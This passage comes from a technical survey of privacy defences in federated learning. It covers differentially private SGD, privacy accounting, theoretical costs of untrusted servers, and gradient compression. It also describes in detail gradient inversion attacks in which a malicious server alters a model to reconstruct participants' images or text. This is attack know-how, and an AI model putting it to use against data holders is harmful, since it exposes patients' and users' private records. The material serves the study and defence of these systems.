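*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), welcomes federated learning because it keeps raw data where it is and makes a breach that exposes everyone's records unlikely. But the report warns organisations not to assume that the exchanged updates are anonymous. Before training begins, each organisation responsible for the data should examine, case by case, whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates. If so, it must put safeguards in place.

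The report says that the central server needs safeguards, as do the participants' devices and the connections between them. It suggests secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy, and adds that no privacy technology "is a silver bullet". It does not say which would be enough for a given federation, and states that its contents do not imply a policy position of the EDPS.

The AEPD and EDPS consider the risk of gradient leakage smaller than researchers do. They write that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, succeeds for only a fraction of the data and may be impossible in most cases. That is probably still right for a hospital that averages over thousands of scans before sending an update, but TIGER made it outdated for small batches of text within about a year.

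## Clipping updates and adding noise

A silo can protect its records without relying on the server or other participants by adding all the necessary noise itself. One unusual record can produce a gradient so large that it stands out from any fixed amount of noise, so the silo first clips each record's gradient, which limits its size, and then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016.

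### The procedure

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, set out DP-SGD for a single training run. A silo that sends gradients to a server would go through these steps in every round:

1. Draw a random batch of L records and compute the gradient gᵢ of each record separately.
2. Measure the length ‖gᵢ‖ of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a fixed bound C, multiply the whole gradient by C/‖gᵢ‖, which brings its length down to C.
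3. Add up the clipped gradients. To every entry of the sum, add an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by L and send the result to the server.
5. Work out how much privacy the silo has spent so far, and stop taking part once it reaches the agreed limit.

In one line, the silo sends

g̃ = (1/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise of standard deviation σC ]

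The noise multiplier σ determines the protection. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 100, each entry of the average carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A batch of 1,000 would reduce that to 0.001, so the noise distorts the average less when batches are large. Multipliers from different papers are not always comparable. For example, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues print the formula with the noise added after dividing by the batch size, which would make the noise 32 times as strong for their batches of 32.

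Clipping lowers accuracy somewhat even before noise is added. It reduces the influence of the records with the longest gradients, which tend to be the ones the model gets badly wrong.

### Records, patients and whole silos

Whom the noise protects depends on what the silo clips. If it clips each record's gradient to a maximum length of C, removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C hides whether that record was included.

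A participant can also clip its entire update to length C. Any two such updates differ by at most 2C, whatever data they came from, so noise in proportion to 2C hides the participant's whole dataset. That is a sensible aim for a phone, whose data all concern one owner, but for a hospital it takes far more noise than protecting individual records. If the hospital clips record by record in a batch of 100, one record can move the average by at most C/100. If it clips the batch gradient as a whole, one record can move it by as much as 2C, so the same protection takes 200 times as much noise. Some published methods have clipped the whole batch but chosen the noise as if each record had been clipped, which protects neither the record nor the hospital.

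Patients with several records need extra care. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues give the general rule: if each record has (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a group of k records has a guarantee with kε in place of ε and

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

in place of δ. For the earlier patient with ten scans at ε = 1, a δ of 0.00001 per scan grows to 0.13. An allowance for exceptions of one in eight is hardly an allowance for exceptions. The hospital can avoid this by adding up the gradients of all of a patient's scans and clipping the total, which makes the patient the protected unit.

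### Why clipping alone hides nothing

Clipping multiplies every entry of a record's gradient by the same factor, which cancels when the server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the bias gradient of −0.4 and the weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20) have a combined length of 0.56. A silo that clips them to 0.1 multiplies them by 0.18 and sends −0.072 and (−0.0144, −0.0576, −0.0360). The division still gives the input, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5).

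*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks that divide the weight gradients by the bias gradients, two older ones and its own, on four image datasets. All three recovered images from clipped gradients with no measurable error. The paper suggests clipping the weight gradients and the bias gradients to different lengths, but this would probably achieve little. The server would recover every pixel too bright or too dark by the same factor, and it could correct that by eye.

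Noise does not cancel. Suppose the silo adds noise of standard deviation s to every entry. The server then computes

(b · x + u) / (b + v)

where b is the bias gradient, x the input, and u and v the noise. As long as s is small compared with b, the result differs from x by roughly s/|b|. In the example, noise of 0.01 on the original gradient blurs each input value by about 0.025, which would barely show in a picture. The same noise on the clipped gradient blurs it by 0.14, because clipping has made b smaller. Each step therefore needs the other: clipping leaves the ratio intact, and noise without clipping may be far too weak for the gradient it has to cover.

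With both clipping and noise, the silo can state a minimum blur that holds for any model. A record's bias gradient and weight gradients at one neuron have a combined length of |b| · √(1 + ‖x‖²), which clipping keeps at or below C. With noise of σC, the ratio s/|b| is therefore at least σ · √(1 + ‖x‖²). For a typical handwritten digit of 784 pixels, the square root is about 9, so even σ = 0.5 gives an error several times the full range from black to white.

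A server that alters the model cannot get round this limit by making many neurons carry the same record. Averaging 100 noisy copies reduces the noise tenfold, but the length limit applies to all the copies together, so each is only a tenth as large as a single copy would be, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

### Counting the privacy spent

The server learns more about a client's data with each round. A server could send the same model 100 times to a silo that uses its full dataset. The silo would return the same gradient with fresh noise each time, and averaging the replies would reduce the noise by a factor of ten. In general, T rounds with noise multiplier σ reveal as much as one round with multiplier σ/√T.

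The simplest way to track total privacy loss is to add up ε and δ over all rounds. The sum is a valid but very pessimistic upper limit. For 100 rounds with σ = 10 and a total δ of 0.00001, the textbook formula gives ε = 0.57 per round, or 57 in total, while an exact calculation gives a total of 4.4. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues list methods that come close to the exact figure, such as Rényi differential privacy and privacy loss distributions. Libraries such as Meta's Opacus apply these methods automatically, so a silo has little reason to rely on the simple sum.

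Choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss even more. If each batch contains a random 1 per cent of the records, most rounds do not include a given patient's data, and the privacy loss per round falls to very roughly a hundredth. This reduction depends on the server not knowing which records were in the batch.

Information theory bounds how much the updates can help an attacker reconstruct a record at a given ε. If the noise is normally distributed and σ is the effective noise multiplier for the whole training run, the updates reveal on average at most 0.72/σ² bits about one record beyond what the attacker already knew. This limit holds for any model, including one that has been altered. The table assumes that δ is 0.00001 and that every record takes part in every round.

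| ε for the whole training run | Equivalent noise multiplier for one round | Most the updates can reveal about one record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.05 bits |
| 8 | 0.60 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 bits |
| 50 | 0.15 | 32 bits |

A recognisable photograph takes thousands of bits, so if a silo has really achieved ε = 10, its operators need not worry that someone will rebuild a scan from nothing. They still have reason to worry about attacks that need far fewer bits, since learning whether a patient was in the data, or has a certain disease, takes only one. Picking the right record from a short list of candidates may take only a few. So ε = 10 is a strong defence against gradient inversion but a weak guarantee of confidentiality, and much of the disagreement over acceptable values of ε comes from people having different attacks in mind.

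### Record-level privacy between silos

Differential privacy does not specify who sees the protected output. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) defines inter-silo record-level differential privacy (ISRL-DP) for hospitals that do not trust the server. Under this definition, the full list of messages that each silo sends during training must satisfy the (ε, δ) condition for any two versions of that silo's dataset that differ in one record, whatever data the other silos hold and whatever they send.

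The "full list of messages" includes every update from every round and any accuracy figures or other statistics that the silo reports. Because the condition must hold however the others behave, colluding silos cannot weaken it, whereas missing shares weaken distributed noise. The condition also holds for anything that others calculate from the messages, including the finished model.

The definition assumes less trust than some older definitions and more than others. In the table, a shuffler is a party that forwards the silos' messages in random order.

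| Form of differential privacy | Must patients trust their own hospital? | The shuffler? | The server and the other hospitals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | No | No | No |
| Between silos (ISRL-DP) | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Central | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Local privacy would require patients to randomise their own test results before their doctor saw them. Lowy and Razaviyayn consider this needlessly strict, since people generally want their own hospital to have accurate information. Under central privacy, the server adds the noise. Protection across silos is weaker for a patient who has records at two hospitals, because each hospital gives a separate guarantee and the two values of ε add up.

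Each silo can also choose its own ε and δ. A psychiatric clinic might choose ε = 0.1 while eight general hospitals choose 1. One silo's choice doesn't affect the others' protection, but it does affect the accuracy of the shared model. With equally large datasets, the clinic's noise would have ten times the standard deviation of a hospital's and a hundred times the variance. In a plain average of the nine updates, this would make the total noise about 3.5 times as strong as if all nine had chosen 1. The server can give the clinic's updates less weight, but the model then learns less from the clinic's patients.

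### What the lack of trust costs in theory

Lowy and Razaviyayn also worked out how much accuracy a federation loses by not trusting its server. They measure how far the trained model's expected loss lies above the lowest loss possible. Let N silos hold n records each, and let the model have d parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable gap is

1/√(nN) + √d / (εn√N) with an untrusted server

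1/√(nN) + √d / (εnN) with central privacy

The first term comes from limited data and would be present even without privacy protection. The second comes from the noise. One record can shift its silo's average gradient by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the silo needs noise of about 1/(εn). Averaging over N silos reduces the independent noise by a factor of √N. A trusted server adds noise only once, to an average that one record can shift by no more than about 1/(nN). The factor √d appears because a noise vector with d entries is about √d times as long as one with a single entry.

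Not trusting the server therefore multiplies the noise term by √N, which is a small penalty in a small federation. Take nine silos with 10,000 records each, a model with 10,000 parameters, and ε = 1:

| Who adds the noise | Data term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| A trusted server | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 0.0044 |
| Each silo | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| Each patient | 0.0033 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

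Only the ratios are meaningful, because the omitted constants depend on the model and the data. With a million phones, each counted as a silo, the two noise terms would differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of 3. Lowy and Razaviyayn also prove that almost no known type of private algorithm could do much better, so better engineering of DP-SGD would not remove the penalty.

A hospital that trained alone on its own 10,000 records would need no noise to protect against a server, and its gap would be about 1/√n, or 0.01. Joining the other eight hospitals would reduce the gap to 0.0067, but this advantage shrinks as the model grows and disappears at around 40,000 parameters in this example. Constants could move that point a long way in either direction, but a federation that wants strong privacy and a large model should check whether it does better than its members would alone.

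The formulas assume that all silos draw their patients from the same population and take part in every round, and that the loss has a known limit on the length of its gradients, so clipping is unnecessary. If the silos' data differ, as hospitals' data usually do, the best guarantee Lowy and Razaviyayn proved for smooth convex losses raises the noise term to the power 4/5, which increases it from 0.0033 to about 0.010 in the example. They leave open whether better algorithms could close this gap.

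Above all, the formulas apply only to convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but deep networks do not. In *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn (2023) explain that no practical algorithm can guarantee a loss close to the minimum for general non-convex losses. They instead prove an upper bound of order (√d/(εn√N))^(4/3) on the squared length of the final gradient. A short gradient means that the loss is nearly flat around the final model, which may or may not be a good one. They also prove guarantees on the loss itself for a narrower class of functions that includes some very wide networks. A federation still has to find out by experiment how much accuracy an ordinary deep network loses.

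Zhang, Nakada and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, reach a much bleaker conclusion for a task that looks simpler. Each of m silos holds n records, and each record is a list of d measurements that vary randomly around unknown averages. At most s of the averages differ from zero, and the federation wants to estimate them. If everything a silo sends must satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, the worst-case squared error of any method is at least of the order of

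min( s/n , sd/(mnε²) )

The term s/n is roughly what one silo could achieve alone. The other term is smaller only if d, the number of measurements per record, is less than mε², where m is the number of silos. With ε = 1, nine silos would gain from working together only if each record had fewer than about nine measurements. If each record had 10,000 measurements, about 10,000 silos would be needed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate estimation from such data requires a trusted server.

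Zhang and colleagues' conclusion applies to estimating averages, not to training models. Their analysis also sets δ to zero, which requires a kind of noise that grows much faster with the number of measurements. They have in mind data with at least about as many measurements as records. The formula cannot hold for very large silos, because silos with billions of records and a hundred measurements could each publish their averages with negligible noise, and combining those averages would easily beat s/n. The warning is serious for small clinics that want to pool genetic data with thousands of measurements per patient.

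### What noise costs in practice

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues trained three image classifiers to tell hot dogs from other food, with a clipping bound of 1.2 and three levels of ε. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 58.4 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
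| ResNet50, pretrained | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| DINOv2, pretrained | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

At ε = 8, the small network found only 34 per cent of the hot dogs, down from 57, but it was so poor to begin with that its results are not very informative. The two pretrained models are more useful evidence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues trained only the last layer of each, which kept d small, and the better model lost less than one percentage point. They trained centrally on one dataset, so these are roughly the losses of a single silo, without the benefit of averaging over several. A hospital that can start from a good public model should consider training only its last layer before giving up on noise.

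You et al. cite far larger drops in performance from two earlier methods. At ε = 10, noise worsened the loss by 57 per cent in one and reduced accuracy by 24 per cent in the other. At ε = 1, it reduced accuracy by 52 per cent. These are the worst cases in the original papers, and nobody ran them side by side with the hot-dog classifiers, but the range from under one point to about half the accuracy shows that ε alone is a poor guide to how much performance will drop.

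Small models can stay accurate despite the noise. Lowy and Razaviyayn predicted medical costs from seven features, using 1,338 insurance records divided among several silos. Their method adds noise to one gradient per round, and from ε = 2 upwards it was about as accurate as FedAvg without privacy. It also beat a version of FedAvg that adds noise to many local steps, especially at low ε. On a dataset about obesity, it beat that version by 10 to 30 per cent at every privacy level.

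Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested whether the noise stops gradient inversion. They attacked a small network for handwritten digits using gradient matching, the approach of Zhu and colleagues. The attack produced a recognisable digit without protection, but only noise with DP-SGD at ε = 8. This result agrees with the limit of a few bits, but it is weak evidence on its own because the attack often failed even on unprotected gradients, and the researchers had to choose starting parameters for which it worked.

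The same test included a second defence, PDP-SGD, a 2024 method that replaces the random noise with an extra term in the loss that penalises large parameters. It made all three food classifiers slightly more accurate than training without privacy, but the attack recovered the digit as well as it did with no defence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues find this surprising for a method with formal guarantees. Their formula offers a simple explanation: the extra term contains no randomness, and an update without randomness has no formal guarantee. When a private method doesn't reduce accuracy, it is worth testing against an attack before anyone relies on it.

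### Photographs recovered at a nominal ε of 10

You et al. report that a server can recover recognisable photographs from updates even after clients clip them and add noise at ε = 10. This appears to contradict the three-bit limit.

In this attack, an active server places extra layers in front of the model the participants mean to train. An image-segmentation model first blacks out the background of each photograph, so the main subject gets a larger share of the limited gradient length. The next layer has about a thousand neurons and, where possible, gives each image its own neuron. The other neurons stay inactive and use none of the gradient length. Further layers produce 500 copies of each bias gradient, which the server averages to remove most of the noise. They also produce entries whose true gradient is zero, which the server uses to measure the noise level. The server then sets every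 pixel that is probably just noise back to black.

The new attack's reconstructions reached 28.5 dB on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, compared with 12.2 dB for the best of five other attacks and 8.2 dB for random pixels. Without its denoising steps, the new attack reached 21.8 dB. You and colleagues compared the results with the blacked-out photographs rather than the originals, which favours their attack because a black background is easy to restore. Even so, many of the subjects are recognisable in the reconstructions.

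The explanation is the formula You and colleagues used to set the standard deviation of the noise, 2C/(mε), where m is the number of records in the smallest dataset. With C = 10, m = 1,000 and ε = 10, the standard deviation is 0.002. The formula assumes that replacing one record changes what the participant sends by at most 2C/m, or 0.02. That would be true if the participant clipped the gradient of each of its 1,000 records and averaged them all. But in their procedure, the participant clips the gradient of a whole batch to length 10, so replacing one record can change the result by up to 20, a thousand times the change the noise was designed to hide.

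Their δ of 0.01 is also far too large. A procedure that published each record outright with a probability of 1 per cent would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and the same δ, yet it would expose about ten people in a dataset of 1,000 records.

The attack therefore neither contradicts the guarantee nor shows what a genuine ε of 10 would allow. You and colleagues took their noise formula and typical settings from published methods for private federated learning, so a hospital that copied them could report ε = 10 in good faith and still leak its images. Before accepting a stated ε, a silo should check that the unit it clips matches the unit in the noise formula.

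### Noise without a clipping bound

Many studies of gradient inversion add noise without clipping and report only its standard deviation. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that this figure means little when the server controls the model. The attack targets LoRA, a popular way to adapt a large language model. Participants leave the original model unchanged and train only small additional matrices, so they send far fewer numbers than usual. A server that supplies both the original model and the matrices can alter them so that the gradient of each matrix column contains one word of the participant's text.

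MineGrad still accurately recovered 16-token Yahoo Answers questions from the language model RoBERTa when Sami and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, whereas noise of 0.001 was enough to weaken TIGER on Gemma 3. The figures come from different models, and MineGrad's altered model produces much larger gradients, so they do not mean that MineGrad is a thousand times better at removing noise.

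The formula that Sami and colleagues derive gives an estimate of the gradient's size. The server adds two entries, +100 and −100, to each token's vector to mark its position, and a weight of 100 in the final layer amplifies the result. For a 16-token text, the gradient of the relevant column is then about three times the token's vector. Noise of 1 therefore blurs each entry of the recovered vector by only about 0.3, and the server has 768 entries from which to identify the word. The part of the gradient that carries one token has a norm of about 400, and the parts for all 16 tokens have a combined norm of more than 1,600.

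If a silo clipped this gradient to length 1, the gradient would shrink more than a thousandfold, and even noise of 0.01 would then probably hide the words. Sami and colleagues found that their attack failed once they clipped gradients to 1, and they suggest that clipping could be a better defence than noise, but they do not say whether the clipped gradients also contained noise. If there was no noise, the attack is probably easy to repair. It divides by a fixed number that is no longer correct after clipping, but the server knows that two entries of every vector should be close to +100 and −100, and it could use them to restore the original scale.

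The server cannot get around clipping followed by noise in the same way, because the silo chooses C and σ itself and no change to the model can raise a record's contribution above C. Participants in a LoRA federation can apply both steps to the small matrices with little extra computation. Since these matrices have far fewer parameters than the full model, the noise should also reduce accuracy less.

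## Compressing updates

Compression shrinks an update after training, unlike LoRA, which shrinks it by training fewer parameters. At the usual 32 bits per entry, a model with 25 million parameters produces a 100-megabyte update each round. Engineers reduce this by sending only some of the entries, using fewer bits per entry, or replacing each layer's gradient with a simpler matrix. All three methods discard information, so many researchers expected them to also make gradient inversion harder.

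### Sparsification

Top-k sparsification sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. The participant adds whatever it left out to its next gradient, so small entries build up until they are large enough to send. If gₜ is the gradient in round t and rₜ is the remainder from earlier rounds, then

sent: cₜ = Topₖ(gₜ + rₜ)

kept: rₜ₊₁ = gₜ + rₜ − cₜ

Suppose a model has a million parameters and k is 10,000. Each entry sent takes 32 bits for its value and 20 for its position, so the update shrinks from 32 million bits to 520,000, about a sixtieth. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes Deep Gradient Compression, a method that cuts the exchange of gradients by 99.9 per cent and reaches compression rates of up to 600 times.

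The remainder matters for accuracy. Luo, Yau and Song (2025) found in *SVDefense* that plain pruning, which sets the small entries to zero and forgets them, made their models less accurate. Carrying the remainder forward suits hospitals better than phones, which may never get a second chance to send it. Secure aggregation cancels much of the saving, because the masks turn the zeros into random numbers that the participant also has to send. To avoid this, all participants would have to send entries from the same positions.

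### Quantization

Quantization sends every entry but rounds it to one of a few levels. Ordinary rounding would introduce a systematic error, since an entry that is always slightly below half a level would always become zero. QSGD, a widely used method, therefore rounds at random. With s levels above zero, the participant computes for each entry gᵢ

u = s · |gᵢ| / ‖g‖

and lets l be u rounded down to a whole number. It sends the level l + 1 with probability u − l, and l otherwise, together with the sign of gᵢ. It also sends the length ‖g‖ once for the whole update. The server reads the entry as ‖g‖ · sign(gᵢ) · level / s. The average level is

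l · (1 − (u − l)) + (l + 1) · (u − l) = u

so the rounding errors cancel out over many rounds and participants. With s = 3 there are seven possible values, which fit into three bits, and the update shrinks to about a tenth.

A single update still becomes noisier, so training may need more rounds. In a long update, nearly every entry is tiny compared with ‖g‖, so rounding to a few levels would turn most entries into zeros and greatly enlarge the rest. Practical versions divide the update into blocks or scale by something else, such as the largest entry.

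The extreme case is signSGD, which sends only the sign of each entry. This takes one bit per entry and reduces the update to 1/32 of its size. The server has to choose the step size itself, and an entry of 0.001 moves its parameter as far as an entry of 1. Training still converges quickly in many cases.

### Low-rank approximation

The weight gradient of a layer is a matrix G with p rows and q columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of very simple matrices:

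G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column of p numbers, each vᵀ is a row of q numbers, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are in descending order. The participant sends only the first k terms, which takes k(p + q + 1) numbers instead of pq. For a 512 × 512 layer with k = 16, that is 16,400 numbers instead of 262,144.

No other sum of k such terms comes closer to G in squared error. The size of the error depends on how fast the singular values fall. Engineers measure it by the share of "energy" the approximation keeps, which is the sum of the first k squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. In Luo and colleagues' tests on small photographs, accuracy rose with the share of energy kept.

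### Why compression seemed to protect

The belief that compression protects data goes back to Zhu and colleagues, who set the smallest entries of the gradient to zero and repeated their attack. Removing up to 10 per cent of the entries had almost no effect, removing 20 per cent left visible flaws in the recovered images, and beyond that the images were unrecognisable. Since other researchers had already compressed gradients by a factor of more than 300 without losing accuracy, Zhu and colleagues recommended compression as a practical defence.

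Their attack failed largely because it did not take the pruning into account. It compared the dummy image's full gradient with a pruned one, so even the true image would have looked like a poor match. But an attacker can see which entries are zero and prune the dummy gradient in the same places. Luo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 90 per cent of the entries removed, and the reconstruction improved from 12.9 to 36.1 dB. Against a variant that removes the largest 5 per cent as well as the smallest 75 per cent, it improved from 9.7 to 35.6 dB. Another defence rounds different layers to different numbers of bits and keeps the range of values secret. An attack that also solved for the range improved the reconstruction from 4.3 to 45.7 dB.

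The division used for the fully connected layer shows why compression hides so little from the server. For the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the participant had a bias gradient of −0.4 and weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20). If it sends only the two largest entries by magnitude, the server receives −0.4 and −0.32, and dividing the second by the first gives exactly 0.8, the second input value. The server also learns that the other two values are at most 0.8, because a larger value would have produced a larger entry, which the participant would have sent instead of −0.32.

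Carrying the remainder forward then reveals more. If the gradient is the same in the next round, the third weight entry builds up to −0.40, and the participant sends it along with another −0.4 for the bias. Over the two rounds, the server has received −0.40 for that weight and −0.8 for the bias, which gives a ratio of 0.5, again exactly right. In real training the gradient changes between rounds, which makes the sums harder to untangle, but the participant has only delayed sending the missing entries.

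Sending only the signs destroys the ratio. The server receives four minus signs, and each division gives 1. But this protects the inputs only if they are all positive. Many image pipelines shift the pixel values so that their average is zero, and the signs then reveal a silhouette by showing which pixels are brighter than average.

An update also contains redundant information about each pixel. If the first layer has 1,000 neurons, each pixel influences 1,000 entries, and keeping the largest 1 per cent still leaves ten per pixel on average. To recover the pixel, the server needs only one of them and the bias gradient of the same neuron. For a single record with pixel values between 0 and 1, no weight gradient is larger than the bias gradient of the same neuron, so if a weight entry survives, the bias entry does too. In the earlier network for recognising digits, removing 99.9 per cent of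 the entries would still leave twice as many numbers as pixels. Even an update with one bit per entry would contain 265 times as many bits as the uncompressed image.

Attacks on other layers can also succeed with limited information. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* reports successful attacks on convolutional networks in which certain layers provided fewer than 5 per cent of the constraints that earlier work considered necessary. MineGrad, the attack on LoRA, still works at 99 per cent sparsification. Enough compression must eventually leave too little information for an attack, but *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) found that this level varies with the dataset, so it is hard to recommend a single ratio.

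### Attacks trained on compressed gradients

*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on compressed updates that doesn't require working out how to reverse each compression method. The server already has the model and knows how participants compress their gradients. It collects images similar to the participants', computes their gradients, compresses them in the same way, and trains a second neural network to turn the compressed gradients back into images. To attack a different defence, the server only has to generate new training examples. One training run took about an hour and a half on consumer graphics cards.

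The table shows the mean squared error for single photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. Lower values mean a worse leak. An image filled with the collection's average colour would score about 0.06.

| Attack and model | Full gradient | Signs only | Largest 1% of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, small network | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| Attack with an image generator, small network | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
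| Learning to Invert, small network | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Learning to Invert, larger network | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

When clients sent only signs, both older attacks did worse than a blank image, while the trained attack recovered the main object. Sparsification did more against the trained attack on the small network, which has 15,000 parameters. Only 150 entries remain for an image with 3,072 values, so the attack must fill in much of the picture from what it has learned about photographs. On the larger network, which has 270,000 parameters, 2,700 entries remain, and the error rose only from 0.018 to 0.023. Larger models are therefore likely to need much stronger compression for the same effect.

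The trained attack also worked on text, recovering 90 per cent of the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages from full gradients and 71 per cent from either the gradients' signs or their largest 1 per cent of entries. A version given only the frequency of each word in the language recovered 88 per cent from the signs and 86 per cent from the largest entries. An older attack, TAG, recovered every token from the signs but only 74 per cent from the full gradients. Wu and colleagues checked this suspicious result and attribute it to a lucky match between TAG's objective and the signs. In their other text task, TAG recovered less than 2 per cent of the tokens from signs. A defence that defeats one attack may therefore help another.

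The attacker needs suitable example data, but not much of it. With 5,000 images, the attack on the small network was nearly as good as with 50,000, and even with 500 it beat the older attacks on compressed gradients. It failed when the example images showed only kinds of objects that were not in the private data, until Wu and colleagues added synthetic images with realistic statistics. A server that attacks hospitals could probably use public collections of scans. Batch size is the more serious limit, because the experiments covered at most four images or one text at a time.

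Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, reconstructed photographs from compressed updates. In their test, a participant trained on 16 photographs for five local epochs before sending its update. The attack first searched for a small version of each photograph, which reduced the unknowns per photograph from 49,152 to 3,072, and then sharpened it with a neural network trained on public photographs. The results were recognisable after three-bit quantization, with or without random rounding, and after 95 per cent sparsification.

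For one-bit updates, the attack has to compare signs, but a sign jumps from −1 to +1 and gives the search no direction in which to improve. Yue and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. The reconstructed images had distorted colours but showed the main objects and much of the background. Their average structural similarity to the originals was only 0.37, where identical images score 1, so the defence could easily look successful from the score alone.

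Such scores can be misleading. An extension of the attack passes the reconstruction to an image generator, which produces a sharp picture with similar content. For one photograph of a dog, this lowered the PSNR from 22.1 to 14.9 dB, but a separate program gave the new picture more of the same tags as the original. The new picture had the right breed, a similar pose and the same dark grass. The extension did not reveal the identity of people in photographs and failed on crowded scenes. Yue and colleagues also assume that the attacker already knows the labels, and they trained their sharpening network on photographs from the same collection as the private ones.

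### Robots that send a gradient at every step

A newer study appears to show that quantization protects better than sparsification. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that learn by trial and error to navigate indoor rooms. The robots send the server a gradient after every step. The attack, called TRACE, reconstructs what a robot's camera saw and which of five actions it took. It works through eight steps in order, using each recovered image as context for the next because the view changes little between steps.

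TRACE reached 18.9 dB from full gradients and identified 99.9 per cent of the actions. When the robots sent only the largest 10 per cent of entries, it reached 18.8 dB and identified the same share of actions. The gradient has 936,102 entries, so a tenth of them still provides more than four entries for every value in the camera picture. Rounding to eight bits also made almost no difference. At four bits, however, TRACE reached only 12.4 dB and identified 37.9 per cent of the actions. At two bits it identified 19.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

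The attack was trained only on exact gradients. Sparsification leaves the large entries exact, whereas coarse rounding changes them, which probably explains much of the difference. An attack trained on rounded gradients, as Wu and colleagues trained theirs on signs, would probably recover more. Even without such training, TRACE identified 41.4 per cent of the actions at two bits when the robots used a different learning algorithm. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure whether robots could still learn to navigate from two-bit gradients.

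Clients can also send one averaged gradient for every few steps, which saves bandwidth too. In tests, averaging eight steps lowered the quality of the reconstructed pictures to 16.0 dB for an attack trained on such averages, and the attack's estimate of the mix of actions was only slightly better than assuming that all five were equally common. Averaging protected the pictures less than four-bit rounding did, but its result is more trustworthy because the attack had adapted to it.

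### SVDefense

SVDefense is a form of low-rank compression that Luo and colleagues designed for privacy first. They reasoned that pruning fails because the surviving entries stay exact, while cutting off an SVD changes nearly every entry in a way that the attacker cannot reverse. For each layer, a participant does the following:

1. It multiplies each output channel's gradient by that gradient's length, so that the approximation preserves large gradients better than small ones.
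2. It computes the singular values, squares them, and scales the squares to add up to one. It then calculates their entropy e, which is high when many singular values matter and low when a few dominate.
3. It keeps just enough singular values for their share of the energy to exceed 1 − exp(−βe), where β is usually 0.3.
4. It sends the shortened matrices, the channel weights and e. The server reverses the channel weighting and rebuilds an approximate gradient.

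The participant keeps at least 78 per cent of the energy at e = 5, but only 26 per cent at e = 1. Luo and colleagues chose this rule because participants whose data came mostly from one class had lower entropy and leaked more. The server also gives participants with higher entropy more influence on the shared model.

The table shows PSNR for updates computed on a single image, under an attack that adapts to pruning. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.03.

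| Defence | Small photographs | Handwritten letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 dB | 36.9 dB |
| Pruning | 19.3 dB | 35.8 dB |
| Gaussian noise | 12.8 dB | 12.1 dB |
| SVDefense | 12.5 dB | 8.6 dB |

A picture in the average colour would also score about 12 dB on the photographs, so the attack recovered very little from the protected updates. When recognising spoken keywords, the model was 79.9 per cent accurate with SVDefense, 78.0 per cent without any defence and 53.5 per cent with Gaussian noise. The gain over the undefended model may come from the server's weighting of participants, which the undefended model lacked. Communication time, including downloads, fell by 24 to 49 per cent across four tasks.

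Luo and colleagues also followed Wu and colleagues in training an attack on protected gradients from similar photographs. The attack reached 14.3 dB, compared with 15.9 dB against stronger Gaussian noise and 17.6 dB against a defence that removes certain frequencies from the gradient. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have such data, but a server that coordinates hospitals may well have access to similar scans.

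SVDefense does not hide the input to a fully connected layer when the gradient comes from a single record. Every row of that gradient is a multiple of the input, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The entropy and the threshold are both zero, but the participant must still keep one singular value, which preserves the whole gradient. The vector v₁ that the participant sends is the input scaled to length one. For the earlier example, it would be (0.21, 0.83, 0.52), a slightly brighter version of the original (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The tests could not reveal this gap because most of them used ResNet-18, an image network whose only fully connected layer is at the very end, far from the pixels.

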